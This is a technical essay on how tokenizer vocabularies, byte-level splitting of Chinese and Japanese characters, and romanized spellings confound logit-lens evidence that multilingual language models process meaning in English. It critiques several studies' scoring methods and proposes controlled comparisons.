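At least three quarters of the English words in these texts are single tokens. The true figures for French could be much higher than the lower bounds, because a few words split into many tokens can raise the average number of tokens per word as much as many words split into two. The lower bounds for Chinese are less reliable, since Chinese has no spaces and one token can cover parts of two words.

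Qwen2.5 needs the most tokens per Chinese word of the six tokenizers, yet it ties for the highest coverage of common Chinese words. Token counts are therefore a poor substitute for coverage, and most of the figures for other vocabularies are counts. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) finds about 25,000 Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen 2 to 3 (17% of the total) and about 21,000 in that of Gemma 1 and 2 (8%). *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that, for 25 languages of India, Gemma 3 typically needs 10% fewer tokens than GPT-4o, while Llama 3 needs 62% more.

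Some gaps between English and other languages remain large. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), languages in non-Latin scripts still take more tokens than English in Qwen3.5-4B, although several have improved since Qwen3. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that the recent MiniMax and MiniCPM5 vocabularies have no tokens for the Lao or Burmese script.

If coverage were the main cause of the English signal, models with large multilingual vocabularies should show much less of it. The evidence is mixed. *LinguaMap* found English leading through most of Qwen-3-32B despite its large vocabulary, but very little English in Bloom-7.1B. Among the established public tokenizers, Bloom's also uses the fewest tokens on the Indian languages, 21% fewer than GPT-4o's. Bloom's developers also trained it on many languages, so its low English score could come from the vocabulary,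 the training data or both.

### Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp-3

The same problem affects the best-known comparison of English-centred models with others. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-2 with two models built for Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on a mixture of 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on data that is 48.6% Japanese and 45.8% English.

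On Japanese cloze prompts, the logit lens decoded mostly English from the intermediate layers of Llama-2, a mix of English and Japanese from Swallow, and mostly Japanese from LLM-jp-3. Translation from French into Chinese gave a similar result. For French "préparation" (准备 in Chinese), Llama-2's intermediate layers decoded to "prepar", LLM-jp-3's to the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow's to both. LLM-jp-3's intermediate language in this translation task was therefore neither English nor a language in the prompt.

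Zhong and colleagues attribute these differences to training data, but a change of vocabulary could produce the same pattern. Their table of models lists data shares and starting points but not tokenizers, so one has to infer what the vocabularies contain. The lens can return only whole tokens, and it returned 準備 as a top token in both Swallow and LLM-jp-3, so both vocabularies probably contain that word as one token. Llama-2's vocabulary has so few Chinese characters that it probably does not. If so, the move from Llama-2 to Swallow added both Japanese training text and new rows for Japanese words in the unembedding matrix, and either change would raise the Japanese score. LLM-jp-3 also differs from Llama-2 in its starting weights and developer.

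The comparison between Swallow and LLM-jp-3 is more useful. If Japanese words have their own tokens in both, coverage alone does not explain why English is so much stronger in Swallow, and Swallow's English-heavy first round of training is the more likely reason. This argument assumes that the two vocabularies cover the test words about equally well, and one shared word is not enough evidence for that.

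The scoring method brings coverage in again. Zhong and colleagues wanted to test words of any length, so they multiplied the lens probabilities of a word's pieces:

$$P(w) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

They take $p_1$ from the hidden state at a given layer, add the correct first token to the prompt, take $p_2$ from the same layer at the new position, and continue to the end of the word. The test is therefore not limited to single-token words. They chose 166 words from a database of Japanese vocabulary, all written with different characters in Chinese and Japanese, so the sample depends less on one tokenizer's vocabulary than the Llama-2 set does.

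When a word's score is the product of its pieces' probabilities, each additional piece can only lower it. In an invented example, a Japanese word has three pieces with lens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while its English translation is a single token with a probability of 0.3. The Japanese word scores 0.15, so English leads by 2 to 1. The starting-token score would count only the first piece, and Japanese would lead by the same ratio. If the vocabulary held the whole Japanese word as one token with a lens probability of 0.6, the word would score 0.6. Adding Japanese tokens to a vocabulary can therefore raise the Japanese curve under this method even if the model's preference between the languages stays the same.

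The results for other languages are inconclusive. Zhong and colleagues tested two models each for Chinese, French and Arabic. In most cases, continued training gave a mixture with plenty of English, while balanced training gave much less English. English sometimes scored higher in Lucie-7B, the French model trained from scratch, but some of the English test words are also French words. The Arabic words came from GPT-4 translations that the researchers could not check themselves.

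One of their experiments is harder to attribute to missing tokens. They asked the models 49 questions about "our country" in the user's language, so that a Japanese prompt calls for an answer about Japan. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered 英語, the Japanese word for English. This error is in the final output, so it does not come from applying the lens too early. But it shows a bias in what the model assumes about the speaker, which is different from the language of its hidden states.

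### One tokenizer, several mixtures of languages

Researchers can separate the effects of training data and vocabulary by training their own models. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. Every model used the same tokenizer, with 119,547 tokens, built from equal amounts of all five languages, so vocabulary cannot explain differences in results between the mixtures.

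Their main tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is a second network that learns to reproduce part of what a model's layers compute. It expresses each hidden state as a short list of active features, each of which ideally responds to something recognizable, such as sports or French text. A feature's output can contribute to several later layers, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text sequences in each language that activate it and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares $p_l$:

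$$H = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

The entropy is zero for a feature that responds to one language and highest for one that responds equally to all five.

In the 12-layer models, this entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The pattern held for every mixture, and also in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English, where entropy peaked at layers 5 and 6. A shared middle region therefore does not require English. This supports the general "concept space" reading but does not show whether the region leans toward English.

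Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between other languages' features and English features rises from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training data grows from 20% to 90%. With a fixed tokenizer, this would be direct evidence that training data pulls the model toward English, but the percentages don't fit the paper's own definition of a language's features. Under that definition, a feature belongs to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so this rule cannot produce an overlap of 77%. The trend may be real, but it is unclear what the percentages measure.

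A smaller result does not depend on that measure. When the researchers asked the models for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, a group of features related to men and women was missing in the model trained on 90% English but appeared in those trained on 50% English or less. All of these models split Arabic words the same way, so the difference must come from the training data.

The tokenizer still mattered. Harrasse and colleagues found that it splits Arabic words into small fragments and that the first layers, up to layer 3, use much of their capacity to reassemble them. Languages whose words were more fragmented also had weaker connections from their tokens to the features that lead to the right answer. They attribute this to a tokenizer "bias toward English", which is surprising for a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language.

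Their own measurements suggest that an equal share of the vocabulary does not guarantee equal coverage, because byte-pair encoding suits some languages' words better than others. When they compared the shared tokenizer with tokenizers made for one language each, none of the five languages had clearly received too little vocabulary. Yet Arabic took 1.97 tokens per word, compared with 1.53 for English. Arabic tokens also matched meaningful parts of words much less often, with a score of 0.10 against 0.42 for English. For example, the tokenizer splits "reading" into "read" and "ing", but it splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar".

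Arabic nevertheless developed the same shared features in the middle layers. In these models, fragmentation seems to delay and weaken the processing of a word but not to determine whether it reaches the shared region. The models are small (about 178 million parameters), and the measurements are of features rather than decoded words. They do not show whether the English hump in a logit-lens plot would grow with the English share of the data.

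### A clean test

Separating the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data would take at least four models, one for each combination of an English-heavy or balanced tokenizer with English-heavy or balanced data. The models should otherwise have the same architecture, starting weights, training length and underlying documents. Researchers would then compare English's lead across the models on the same prompts. If the lead depended mainly on the data, token coverage would be a minor factor. If it depended mainly on the tokenizer, much of the usual conclusion about English would need revision.

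Half of this design already exists in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which released 14 models of about one billion parameters each that differ only in their tokenizers, including those of Llama-3.2, Qwen-3 and Gemma-2. The models trained on 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. When two vocabularies share a token, its vector starts with the same values in both models. Altıntaş and colleagues built the models to study how well they cope with typing errors and unusual spellings, but the "fleur" prompt would also work on them as a test of coverage, at least with Italian in place of French.

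Even these models differ in more than their tokenizers. Each was trained on the same number of tokens, but a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer was trained on about 471 gigabytes of text, while the one that reads single bytes was trained on about 100. Altıntaş and colleagues thought that training on equal amounts of text would be worse, because the models would then take different numbers of training steps, but they trained four models that way as a check. Vocabulary size also changes the number of parameters. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) describes another set of models that differ only in their tokenizers, and their input and output matrices also had to change size with the vocabulary.

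The choice of words would matter as much as the choice of models. Words that are single tokens in every vocabulary are scored the same way in each model, so they would show whether a different tokenizer changes the model's hidden states. Words that are whole in one vocabulary but split in another would show that effect plus the effect of losing their own token. The difference between the two groups, matched for frequency, would estimate how much of the English lead comes from scoring words by their pieces.

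## What happens when Chinese or Japanese words are split into pieces or bytes?

Scoring a word by its pieces can raise or lower its language's score, depending on the pieces. An English word breaks into strings of letters, such as "fl" and "ower", while a Chinese character can break into bytes. A single byte can begin thousands of other characters.

### From characters to bytes

Unicode, the international standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. The code point of 花 is U+82B1, where 82B1 is a number in base 16. UTF-8, the most common encoding, turns code points into bytes by a fixed rule, which Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, set out in full. A character in this range takes three bytes. The first starts with the bits 1110 and the other two start with 10, and the sixteen bits of the code point fill the remaining places:

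$$\text{82B1} = 1000\;\,001010\;\,110001 \;\rightarrow\; \underline{1110}1000\;\;\underline{10}001010\;\;\underline{10}110001 = \text{E8 8A B1}$$

Wendler and colleagues print the middle byte as B4, which would make the character 贱 ("cheap"). This slip does not affect their score, which uses only the first byte.

That first byte contains only four bits of the code point, so all 4,096 code points from U+8000 to U+8FFF share it. All of them are Han characters, which both Chinese and Japanese use. Probability on E8 therefore suggests that a Han character comes next, but not that it means "flower". In other scripts, the first byte can be more or less informative.

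| Character | Code point | Bytes | Code points with the same first byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 花 ("flower") | U+82B1 | E8 8A B1 | 4,096, all Han characters |
| は (Japanese "ha") | U+306F | E3 81 AF | 4,096, including kana, punctuation and rare Han characters |
| г (Cyrillic "g") | U+0433 | D0 B3 | 64, all Cyrillic |
| अ (Devanagari "a") | U+0905 | E0 A4 85 | 2,048, in scripts including Devanagari, Tamil and Thai |

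Japanese can write "flower" as 花 or as はな in kana, its syllable characters, so a Japanese answer may begin with the byte E8 or E3. E3 is better evidence for Japanese, although it also begins the Chinese full stop. Russian letters begin with either D0, as in гора ("mountain"), or D1, as in цветок ("flower"). Both bytes suggest Cyrillic, but neither distinguishes Russian from Serbian. E0 does not identify a script, because several scripts share it.

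### Why the bias can go either way

Suppose that a character has no token of its own, so the researcher has to score it by its first byte. Let $r$ be the share of the byte's probability that belongs to this character and not to the others that begin with the same byte. Counting all of the byte's probability then overstates the character by a factor of $1/r$. But, as with any shared first piece, the byte's row in the unembedding matrix may also match the concept less closely than a row for this character alone would. If the poorer match costs $\delta$ logits, the net error in the logarithm of the score is roughly

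$$\ln\frac{1}{r} - \delta$$

If a tenth of the byte's probability belongs to the character, the first term is 2.3. The Chinese score is then about 3.7 times too high with a penalty of 1 logit, and about 5.5 times too low with a penalty of 4 logits. Wendler and colleagues measured neither the character's share of the byte's probability nor the penalty, so we cannot assume that splitting a word into bytes always favours English.

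The direction is clearer for 花, because it does have its own token. A string can usually be split into tokens in many ways, but a tokenizer returns only one, which *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) calls the proper tokenization. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary can spell "aaaa" as "aaa" plus "a" or as "aa" twice, but its tokenizer always returns the single token "aaaa". Similarly, Llama-2's tokenizer always returns 花 as one token, never as the three byte tokens E8 8A B1.

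The byte token E8 therefore appeared in Llama-2's training text only as the start of other characters. Because the model's vocabulary has tokens for fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, more than three thousand characters that begin with E8 have no token of their own. Any probability on E8 almost certainly belongs to one of these. Counting it toward 花 can only raise the Chinese score, so the byte entry cannot explain why English leads in the "fleur" example. Counting "f" and "fl" toward English inflates the English score in the same way.

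Wendler and colleagues also included byte spellings for Russian, where they probably contribute little. Llama-2's vocabulary has some whole Russian words, and its tokenizer builds words from characters, so the common Russian letters must have tokens too. The tokenizer therefore almost never uses the byte tokens D0 and D1. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that single-byte tokens are common among the tokens that models have hardly learned. Llama-2 also has a byte token for each ordinary English letter, which its tokenizer never uses because the letter already has another token. Training does little to fit the rows of rarely or never used tokens to any meaning, so their scores are poor evidence about language.

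### Tokens that hold part of a character

Apart from its byte tokens, Llama-2's vocabulary contains only whole characters and strings of them. Firestone and colleagues list Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma as byte-fallback models of the same kind. Llama 3, Qwen and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 have byte-level tokenizers, which apply byte-pair encoding directly to bytes, so a token need not be a complete character. The algorithm keeps the shorter pieces after joining them, as *Fishing for Magikarp* explains, and this can leave fragments of characters in the vocabulary.

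Some tokenizers split many Chinese characters into such fragments. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, ran 4,895 characters through three tokenizers and found that GPT-4's splits 89% of them, Llama 3's 64% and GPT-4o's 57%. Qwen's tokenizer very rarely splits one. The percentages weight rare and common characters equally, so the share of split characters in ordinary text should be much lower.

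In Llama 3, 茶 ("tea") has its own token, but 茎 ("stem") is split into two tokens, the fragment E8 8C and the byte 8E. The bytes of 茶 are E8 8C B6, so they also begin with this fragment. A researcher who adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could start 茶 would therefore include one that the tokenizer uses for 茎 but not for 茶. The error is smaller than with a single-byte token, because only 64 characters start with E8 8C, compared with 4,096 that start with E8.

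A character's first two bytes can also narrow down its meaning. Unicode arranges Han characters by radical, a component that often hints at meaning. For example, 花, 茶 and 茎 all contain the "grass" radical. Haslett found that characters with the same first two bytes share a radical about 84% of the time, versus about 2% for random pairs. Haslett also asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B whether pairs of characters had the same radical, how similar their meanings were, and which of five characters was the odd one out. In all three tasks, the models made systematic errors when the shared tokens did not match the radicals, which suggests that the models use fragments of characters as clues to meaning.

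A fragment such as E8 8C might therefore match the idea of a plant fairly well, which would make the penalty $\delta$ small. But "tea" would then also score well when the hidden state represents some other plant. Haslett's tests measured the models' answers, not the rows of their unembedding matrices. Chinese may also be a special case. Haslett and Cai (2025) found in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that GPT-4's tokens are uninformative about meaning in languages with non-Latin scripts, although GPT-4o's are better.

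Fragments also make lens plots harder to read. Software cannot display an incomplete character, so it usually prints a replacement symbol, often a question mark in a diamond. The bytes E8 8C and E0 A4 both appear as this symbol, although the first pair begins Han characters and the second begins letters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) plotted how a model rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. They chose Llama-2-13B because its tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama-3's tokenizer splits these characters into byte-level pieces, which they say obscures the results. Llama-3's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama-2's, so a larger vocabulary does not guarantee more readable output.

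This problem affects some languages more than others. An unaccented Latin letter takes only one byte, so a tokenizer cannot split it, and English words stay readable even in small pieces. But if a Hindi word appears as a row of replacement symbols, a reader may mistake it for noise, and a language-identification program has no letters to work with. Someone using such a program could then conclude that the hidden states favour English when in fact they favour Hindi.

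Printing the bytes instead of the text solves most of this. The bytes E0 A4 begin only Devanagari characters, so a reader can still recognize the script. Some tokens combine a complete character with part of the next one. Firestone and colleagues show how an OpenAI tokenizer splits the opening of the *Rigveda*, "agnimīḷe" ("I praise Agni"), into twelve tokens, one of which contains a complete sign and the first two bytes of the next letter.

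### Tokens that hold several characters

A token can also be longer than the word a researcher is looking for. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a tokenizer may join characters across a word boundary. For example, 北京大学生 can mean "university students in Beijing", with a boundary after 北京 ("Beijing"). If the vocabulary contains 北京大学 ("Peking University"), the tokenizer may split the phrase into 北京大学 and 生. A lens that decodes 北京大学 would give the right language but the wrong meaning. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024) reports that wrong divisions keep models from understanding their input precisely, and that the problem is more obvious in Chinese.

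The starting-token score allows for tokens shorter than the target word but not for longer ones. For 音乐 ("music"), it counts both 音 and 音乐. It sensibly excludes 音乐会 ("concert"), a different word, but for 花 ("flower") it also excludes the synonym 花朵. If a vocabulary has 花朵 as one token and the lens gives it a high probability, the Chinese score misses a correct answer.

The score can also count a wrong answer as correct. 花 can mean "spend" as well as "flower", as in 花钱 ("spend money"). *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* notes that a Chinese character's meaning often becomes specific only in combination with other characters. The context of the "fleur" prompt leaves little doubt about the meaning, but in open-ended text a single decoded 花 does not show which meaning the model is representing or which word it will write.

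Even if a vocabulary contains 音乐 as one token, the model could still write the word as 音 followed by 乐. Whether a score should count both spellings depends on whether the model treats them as the same word. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. When researchers gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct Chinese text one character at a time, its score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 on a Chinese version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 78.8 to 76.8 on Chinese maths problems. These results show that the model can read the unusual spelling, but not how much probability it gives that spelling when writing.

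### Chinese or Japanese?

Even a character with its own token may not identify a language. Unicode gives 花 the same code point in Chinese and Japanese, so it has the same bytes and tokens in both. Wendler and colleagues' sample prompt contains five Chinese words, four of which are written with the same character in Japanese: 座 ("seat"), 雪 ("snow"), 山 ("mountain") and 花. The fifth, 德 ("virtue"), is normally written 徳 in Japanese. They count 花 as Chinese because the prompt asks for Chinese, but if it asked for Japanese, the same token with the same probability would count as Japanese.

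This does not affect the comparison between English and the target language, but it matters when researchers claim that a model passes through a third language. For example, Zhong and colleagues decoded 準備 ("preparation") from LLM-jp-3 and counted it as Japanese, but the word is written the same way in Traditional Chinese, the form common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Japanese is still the more likely reading, but the evidence for it comes from the model's training data, more than 94% of which is Japanese and English, rather than from the lens.

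音楽, the Japanese word for "music", would be better evidence, because Chinese writes the second character as 乐 or 樂. But if the tokenizer splits the word after 音, the first token is the same in both languages, and only the second can distinguish them. Sometimes the first byte of a character can help distinguish written forms. Zhong and colleagues' lens plots for "préparation" include the byte E5, which begins the simplified Chinese 准备. This byte rules out 準備, the Japanese and traditional Chinese form, which begins with E6, but thousands of other characters also begin with E5.

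*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) does not separate Chinese from Japanese tokens in its logit-lens analysis, because the two languages share so many characters. It reports only English against non-English tokens. The study starts with Swallow, a version of Qwen-3-8B further trained on Japanese, and trains it to write out its reasoning in Japanese before answering. Jinnai applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning to find out whether this training changed the model's internal processing as well as its output.

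On science questions in English, the original Qwen-3 switched to English at an earlier layer than the other two models. Swallow and the new model had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow switched to English and the new model to non-English tokens. But when Jinnai read the tokens directly, the new model's seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers, while Swallow and Qwen-3 produced many Chinese ones. The similar curves therefore do not show that Swallow and the new model share a latent language, since Chinese tokens may raise Swallow's curve while Japanese tokens raise the new model's. For this reason, Jinnai did not draw a quantitative conclusion that the new model reasons in Japanese rather than Chinese.

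The finished reasoning is much easier to classify because Japanese sentences normally contain hiragana, the kana used for grammatical endings and particles, and Chinese sentences do not. Jinnai counted a reasoning text as Japanese if it contained at least one hiragana character. By this measure, the new model reasoned in Japanese on 100% of the problems in every benchmark, including those in English. The rule is lenient for a long text, but applying it to single tokens in lens output would miss many Japanese words, such as 花 and 準備, which contain no hiragana even when they are Japanese.

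### Scoring an answer that takes several tokens

An invented example shows how much the scoring method matters. Suppose a vocabulary has no token for 茎 ("stem"), so a model has to write it as the bytes E8, 8C and 8E. At some layer, the lens gives "stem" a probability of 0.15 and E8 a probability of 0.20.

Without byte entries, the Chinese score is zero, and English leads only because the method cannot detect the Chinese word. If the researcher counts E8 as the first byte of 茎, Chinese leads 0.20 to 0.15. This assumes the probability on E8 belongs to 茎, which is reasonable only when the context makes other characters that begin with E8 unlikely. Calculating the score with and without the byte would show how much the result depends on it.

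Whole-sequence scoring, the method of Zhong and colleagues, does not need this assumption. If 8C and 8E have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 once the bytes before them are in the prompt, the score for the whole character is

$$0.20 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.024$$

English now leads by about 6 to 1. The Chinese score no longer includes other characters, but the method assumes the lens works equally well for every piece. A middle layer may not yet show which byte comes next, even if the model eventually writes the correct one. A character split into several pieces will therefore seem to emerge later than one with its own token.

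Once E8 is in the prompt, English is practically ruled out, so the later factors, the probabilities of 8C and 8E, mainly measure whether the model can finish the character. They provide little evidence about whether it preferred Chinese to English at the start. Reporting the first probability separately would keep these two questions apart.

A common way to compare strings of different lengths is to take the $n$-th root of the product of the token probabilities, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Here the cube root is 0.29, and Chinese again scores highest. But this number is an average per token, not the probability of the word. It is also higher for words whose later pieces are easy to guess, as the last bytes of a character often are.

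Another option is to decode several tokens in a row without choosing a target word, as *LinguaMap* does. Suppose the lens decodes E8 and 8C at the first two positions, but gives B6 more probability than 8E at the third. The result is 茶, so the method finds the wrong word but still identifies Chinese characters. That may be enough for studying language, though not for studying meaning. The method also assumes that pieces from neighbouring positions belong together.

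The researcher has to join the bytes before converting them into text. Firestone and colleagues prove that converting each piece separately can give a different result, because an incomplete character becomes a replacement symbol and its bytes are lost. Even correctly joined bytes can form the wrong character. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes a model that writes one byte at a time, reports that a superscript sometimes came out as a currency symbol with the same first byte. Its developers block bytes that would make the text invalid, but they note that this cannot prevent valid but wrong characters. With a lens, such a filter could even create false evidence. If an early layer returned a random byte between E5 and E9, the filter would complete it into a Han character, which a language-identification program might count as Chinese.

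The number of tokens also matters when researchers average over the steps of an answer. Gurgurov and colleagues measure the fraction of steps at which the lens's top token is a Latin-letter piece of the word and has a probability above 0.1. If a word takes three steps and two meet this criterion, the fraction is 67%. If another tokenizer needs six steps for that word and still only two meet it, the fraction drops to 33%. The same problem affects comparisons between scripts within one model when the tokenizer splits some scripts more finely than others.

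A researcher who only needs to identify the script can add up all tokens in that script instead of assembling words, as Qian and Scherrer did for Gemma-3-4b. With a byte-fallback tokenizer like Gemma-3's, most tokens contain whole characters and are easy to sort by script. With a byte-level tokenizer, the researcher needs a rule for tokens that contain only part of a character. The bytes E0 A4 can count as Devanagari, but E0 alone could begin a character in Devanagari, Tamil or Thai, so it should count toward none of them.

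## Are Latin-letter readings English, or the target word in another script?

When the logit lens decodes a hidden state into Latin letters, the result may not be English, because French and Turkish use these letters too and people can write almost any language in them. If a model is about to write in another language, a Latin-letter token could be an English word, a cognate that both languages spell alike, a first piece that the English word and the target word share, or a transliteration, which spells the target word by its sound. For example, the Hindi word for "flower", फूल, becomes "phool" in Latin letters. If the lens shows "phool" just before the model writes फूल, the token is the Hindi word in Latin letters.

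One token can fit several of these descriptions. Saji and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B to translate the French word for "flower" into Malayalam written in Latin letters, and the lens returned "push", which is both an English word and the start of "pushpam", a Malayalam word for "flower".

### Cognates and shared first pieces

French "fruit" and English "fruit" are the same string, so the lens cannot show which language a hidden state represents. Wendler and colleagues therefore dropped test words that share their first token with the English translation. They also dropped words for which the translation program had used a different word in the cloze description.

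Of the 139 Chinese test words, 115 remained in the Russian set, 104 in the German set and 56 in the French set. Cyrillic letters never match Latin ones, so the 24 missing Russian words were probably lost to translation problems. If French lost about as many words for the same reason, the shared-token rule removed around 60 French words, or two fifths of the original set. The French curves therefore describe words that do not begin like their English equivalents. These may also be the words for which the model separates the two languages most sharply.

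By the same estimate, the rule removed only about 11 German words, although German and English share much everyday vocabulary. This may be because German capitalizes nouns. If the comparison was case-sensitive, German "Hand" and English "hand" would count as different words, and "Hand" would stay in the set.

The rule compares words only in their normal spelling, so it misses transliterations. Russian нос ("nose") passes because it shares no characters with "nose", but its Latin spelling is "nos". If the lens returned "no" or "nos" in a layer before the model outputs нос, the starting-token score would count it as English. This cannot happen in the "fleur" example, because 花 is "hua" in Latin letters, which starts differently from "flower".

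### Latent romanization

Saji and colleagues looked for such spellings directly and called the phenomenon latent romanization. They tested Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, and two versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, one trained to follow instructions, on Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. They took the test words from Wendler and colleagues' set, translated them with Llama 3.3 70B and checked the translations by hand. They used separate programs to convert the Indian-language, Chinese and Georgian answers to Latin letters. For the Indian languages, they chose one that produces the spellings native speakers commonly use.

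The researchers guided the model through each word one token at a time. At every step, they applied the logit lens to the last ten layers, where their sample plots had shown coherent Latin-letter spellings. They counted a layer as romanized if at least one accepted piece of the Latin spelling had a probability above 0.1. For layer $l$, the latent fraction is then

$$F(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{l,t}^{(i)}$$

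where $N$ is the number of words, $T_i$ is the number of steps in word $i$, and $r_{l,t}^{(i)}$ is 1 if the layer meets the criterion at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Saji and colleagues found latent romanization in every language except Chinese. It usually became more common just before the last layers. In most languages, the latent fraction ranged from 0 to 0.01 at the first step of a word and from 0 to 0.2 at the last step. The abstract says that intermediate layers "frequently" represent words in romanized form, but the list of findings says "occasionally", which fits these numbers better.

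Saji and colleagues suggest that the first token of a word is harder to predict than the last. Once most of the word is written, the model may compute the ending a few layers early and represent it in Latin letters until the layers that handle the native script. Latent romanization was also more common when the model only had to copy a word. The copying prompts contain only native-script words, so the Latin letters cannot come from the prompt.

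They attribute the Chinese exception to the language's writing system, whose characters do not spell out sounds, and to the relatively large amount of Chinese training data. Tokenization could also contribute. If a Chinese word is a single token, it has only a first step, and latent romanization is rare at that step in the other languages too.

### Could the matches be chance?

The criterion accepts any prefix of the Latin spelling at the first step, any substring, however short, at the middle steps, and any suffix at the last step. If a tokenizer splits फूल into three tokens, the criterion accepts the following pieces of "phool", provided that they are in the vocabulary.

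| Step | Accepted pieces of "phool" |
|---|---|
| First | p, ph, pho, phoo, phool (with or without a leading space) |
| Middle | p, ph, pho, phoo, phool, h, ho, hoo, hool, o, oo, ool, ol, l |
| Last | l, ol, ool, hool, phool |

The model writes the vowel at the middle step, so the best match would be "oo", but "p", "h" and "l", which belong to other parts of the word, also count as matches. If the lens returned one random letter, drawn with the letter frequencies of English text, it would match about one time in five at the middle step and one time in 25 at the last. Real lens output is not random letters, so these figures do not estimate the study's error rate, but they do suggest that a match at a middle step can be weak evidence.

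To avoid one kind of false match, Saji and colleagues discarded any word whose Latin spelling shared an accepted piece with its English translation. This strict rule would exclude Hindi "rassi" because it and English "rope" both begin with "r". It would even exclude the paper's opening illustration, in which the model translates "door" into Hindi as "darwaza".

But the rule covers only the English translation, not other English words. In one of the sample plots, Llama-2-13B translates "time" into the Hebrew word for it ("zman" in Latin letters), and the lens returns "man" and "an", which are pieces of "zman" but also English words. Ukrainian "dobro" ("good") similarly produces "bro".

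Comparing each word's readings with the Latin spelling of an unrelated word of the same length would give a baseline for accidental matches. If the readings for "phool" matched "phool" in 15% of steps and the unrelated word in 12%, most of the matches would be accidental. *RomanLens* reports no such comparison. It says that a threshold of 0.1 gave fewer false detections and more true ones than 0.05 or 0.01, but does not explain how the researchers told true detections from false ones.

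A study of Serbian shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, gave Gemma-3 models the same sentences in both alphabets and recorded which features were active in their hidden states. On average, 58% of the features active for at least one version were active for both, compared with 28% for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets. The shared meaning clearly mattered, but nearly half of the overlap would have appeared without it.

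*RomanLens* still gives evidence of latent romanization, even without a baseline. Its highest rates come from the last step, where only endings count, so the loose rule for middle steps cannot have produced them. The plots also contain long matches that are hard to attribute to chance, such as "ape" for the end of Greek "agape" ("love").

Even a real match does not show that the model spells the word in Latin letters first. The unembedding matrix rows for "l" and the Hindi letter ल may point in similar directions, because both letters stand for the same sound and appear in the same names. A hidden state approaching ल would then also give "l" a high score. The same ambiguity arises with "flower" and 花, but it is harder to resolve here because the Latin letters often appear only a few layers before the native ones.

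### Does the model treat "phool" and फूल as the same word?

Saji and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model gets the same concept from both spellings. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B translate into Italian in two runs, one from the Hindi word for a concept such as "elephant" and the other from the Malayalam word for a different concept, such as "sun". They copied the hidden states at the last token of the Hindi word, from a given layer onward, into the corresponding position in the Malayalam run. If the model then wrote the Italian for "elephant", the copied states had carried the concept.

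They repeated this with the Hindi word in Latin letters and compared how likely the model was to give the copied concept at each layer. The two curves were almost the same, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical) below 0.01. The result also held when they averaged the copied states over several Indian languages, which reduces the effect of any one language's quirks.

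This is good evidence that the model extracts similar concepts from both spellings of a common word. It is only weak evidence about latent romanization, because the experiment changes the spelling of the input, while latent romanization concerns the word the model is about to write. Both spellings could lead to the same concept, which might not be tied to any script.

Saji and colleagues also conclude that the model understands romanized text about as well as native text, which is too broad. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested seven models on dialects of Bangla and found that they consistently did worse with Latin letters than with the native script. With no examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini scored 62.1 on native-script input and 57.8 on romanized input, measured by overlap with a reference translation. Mistral scored 29.4 and 23.2. A model may recognize common words equally well in either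 script but still have more trouble with whole sentences in a romanized dialect.

Other evidence seems to contradict the patching result more directly. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched Llama and Gemma models for neurons and features that respond mainly to particular languages. When they converted text to Latin letters, a mostly different set of these units responded. This set's overlap was typically below 0.3 with the native-script units and close to zero with the English units. They concluded that "Romanization does not lead to Anglicization." The pattern persisted in larger models that could translate romanized text well.

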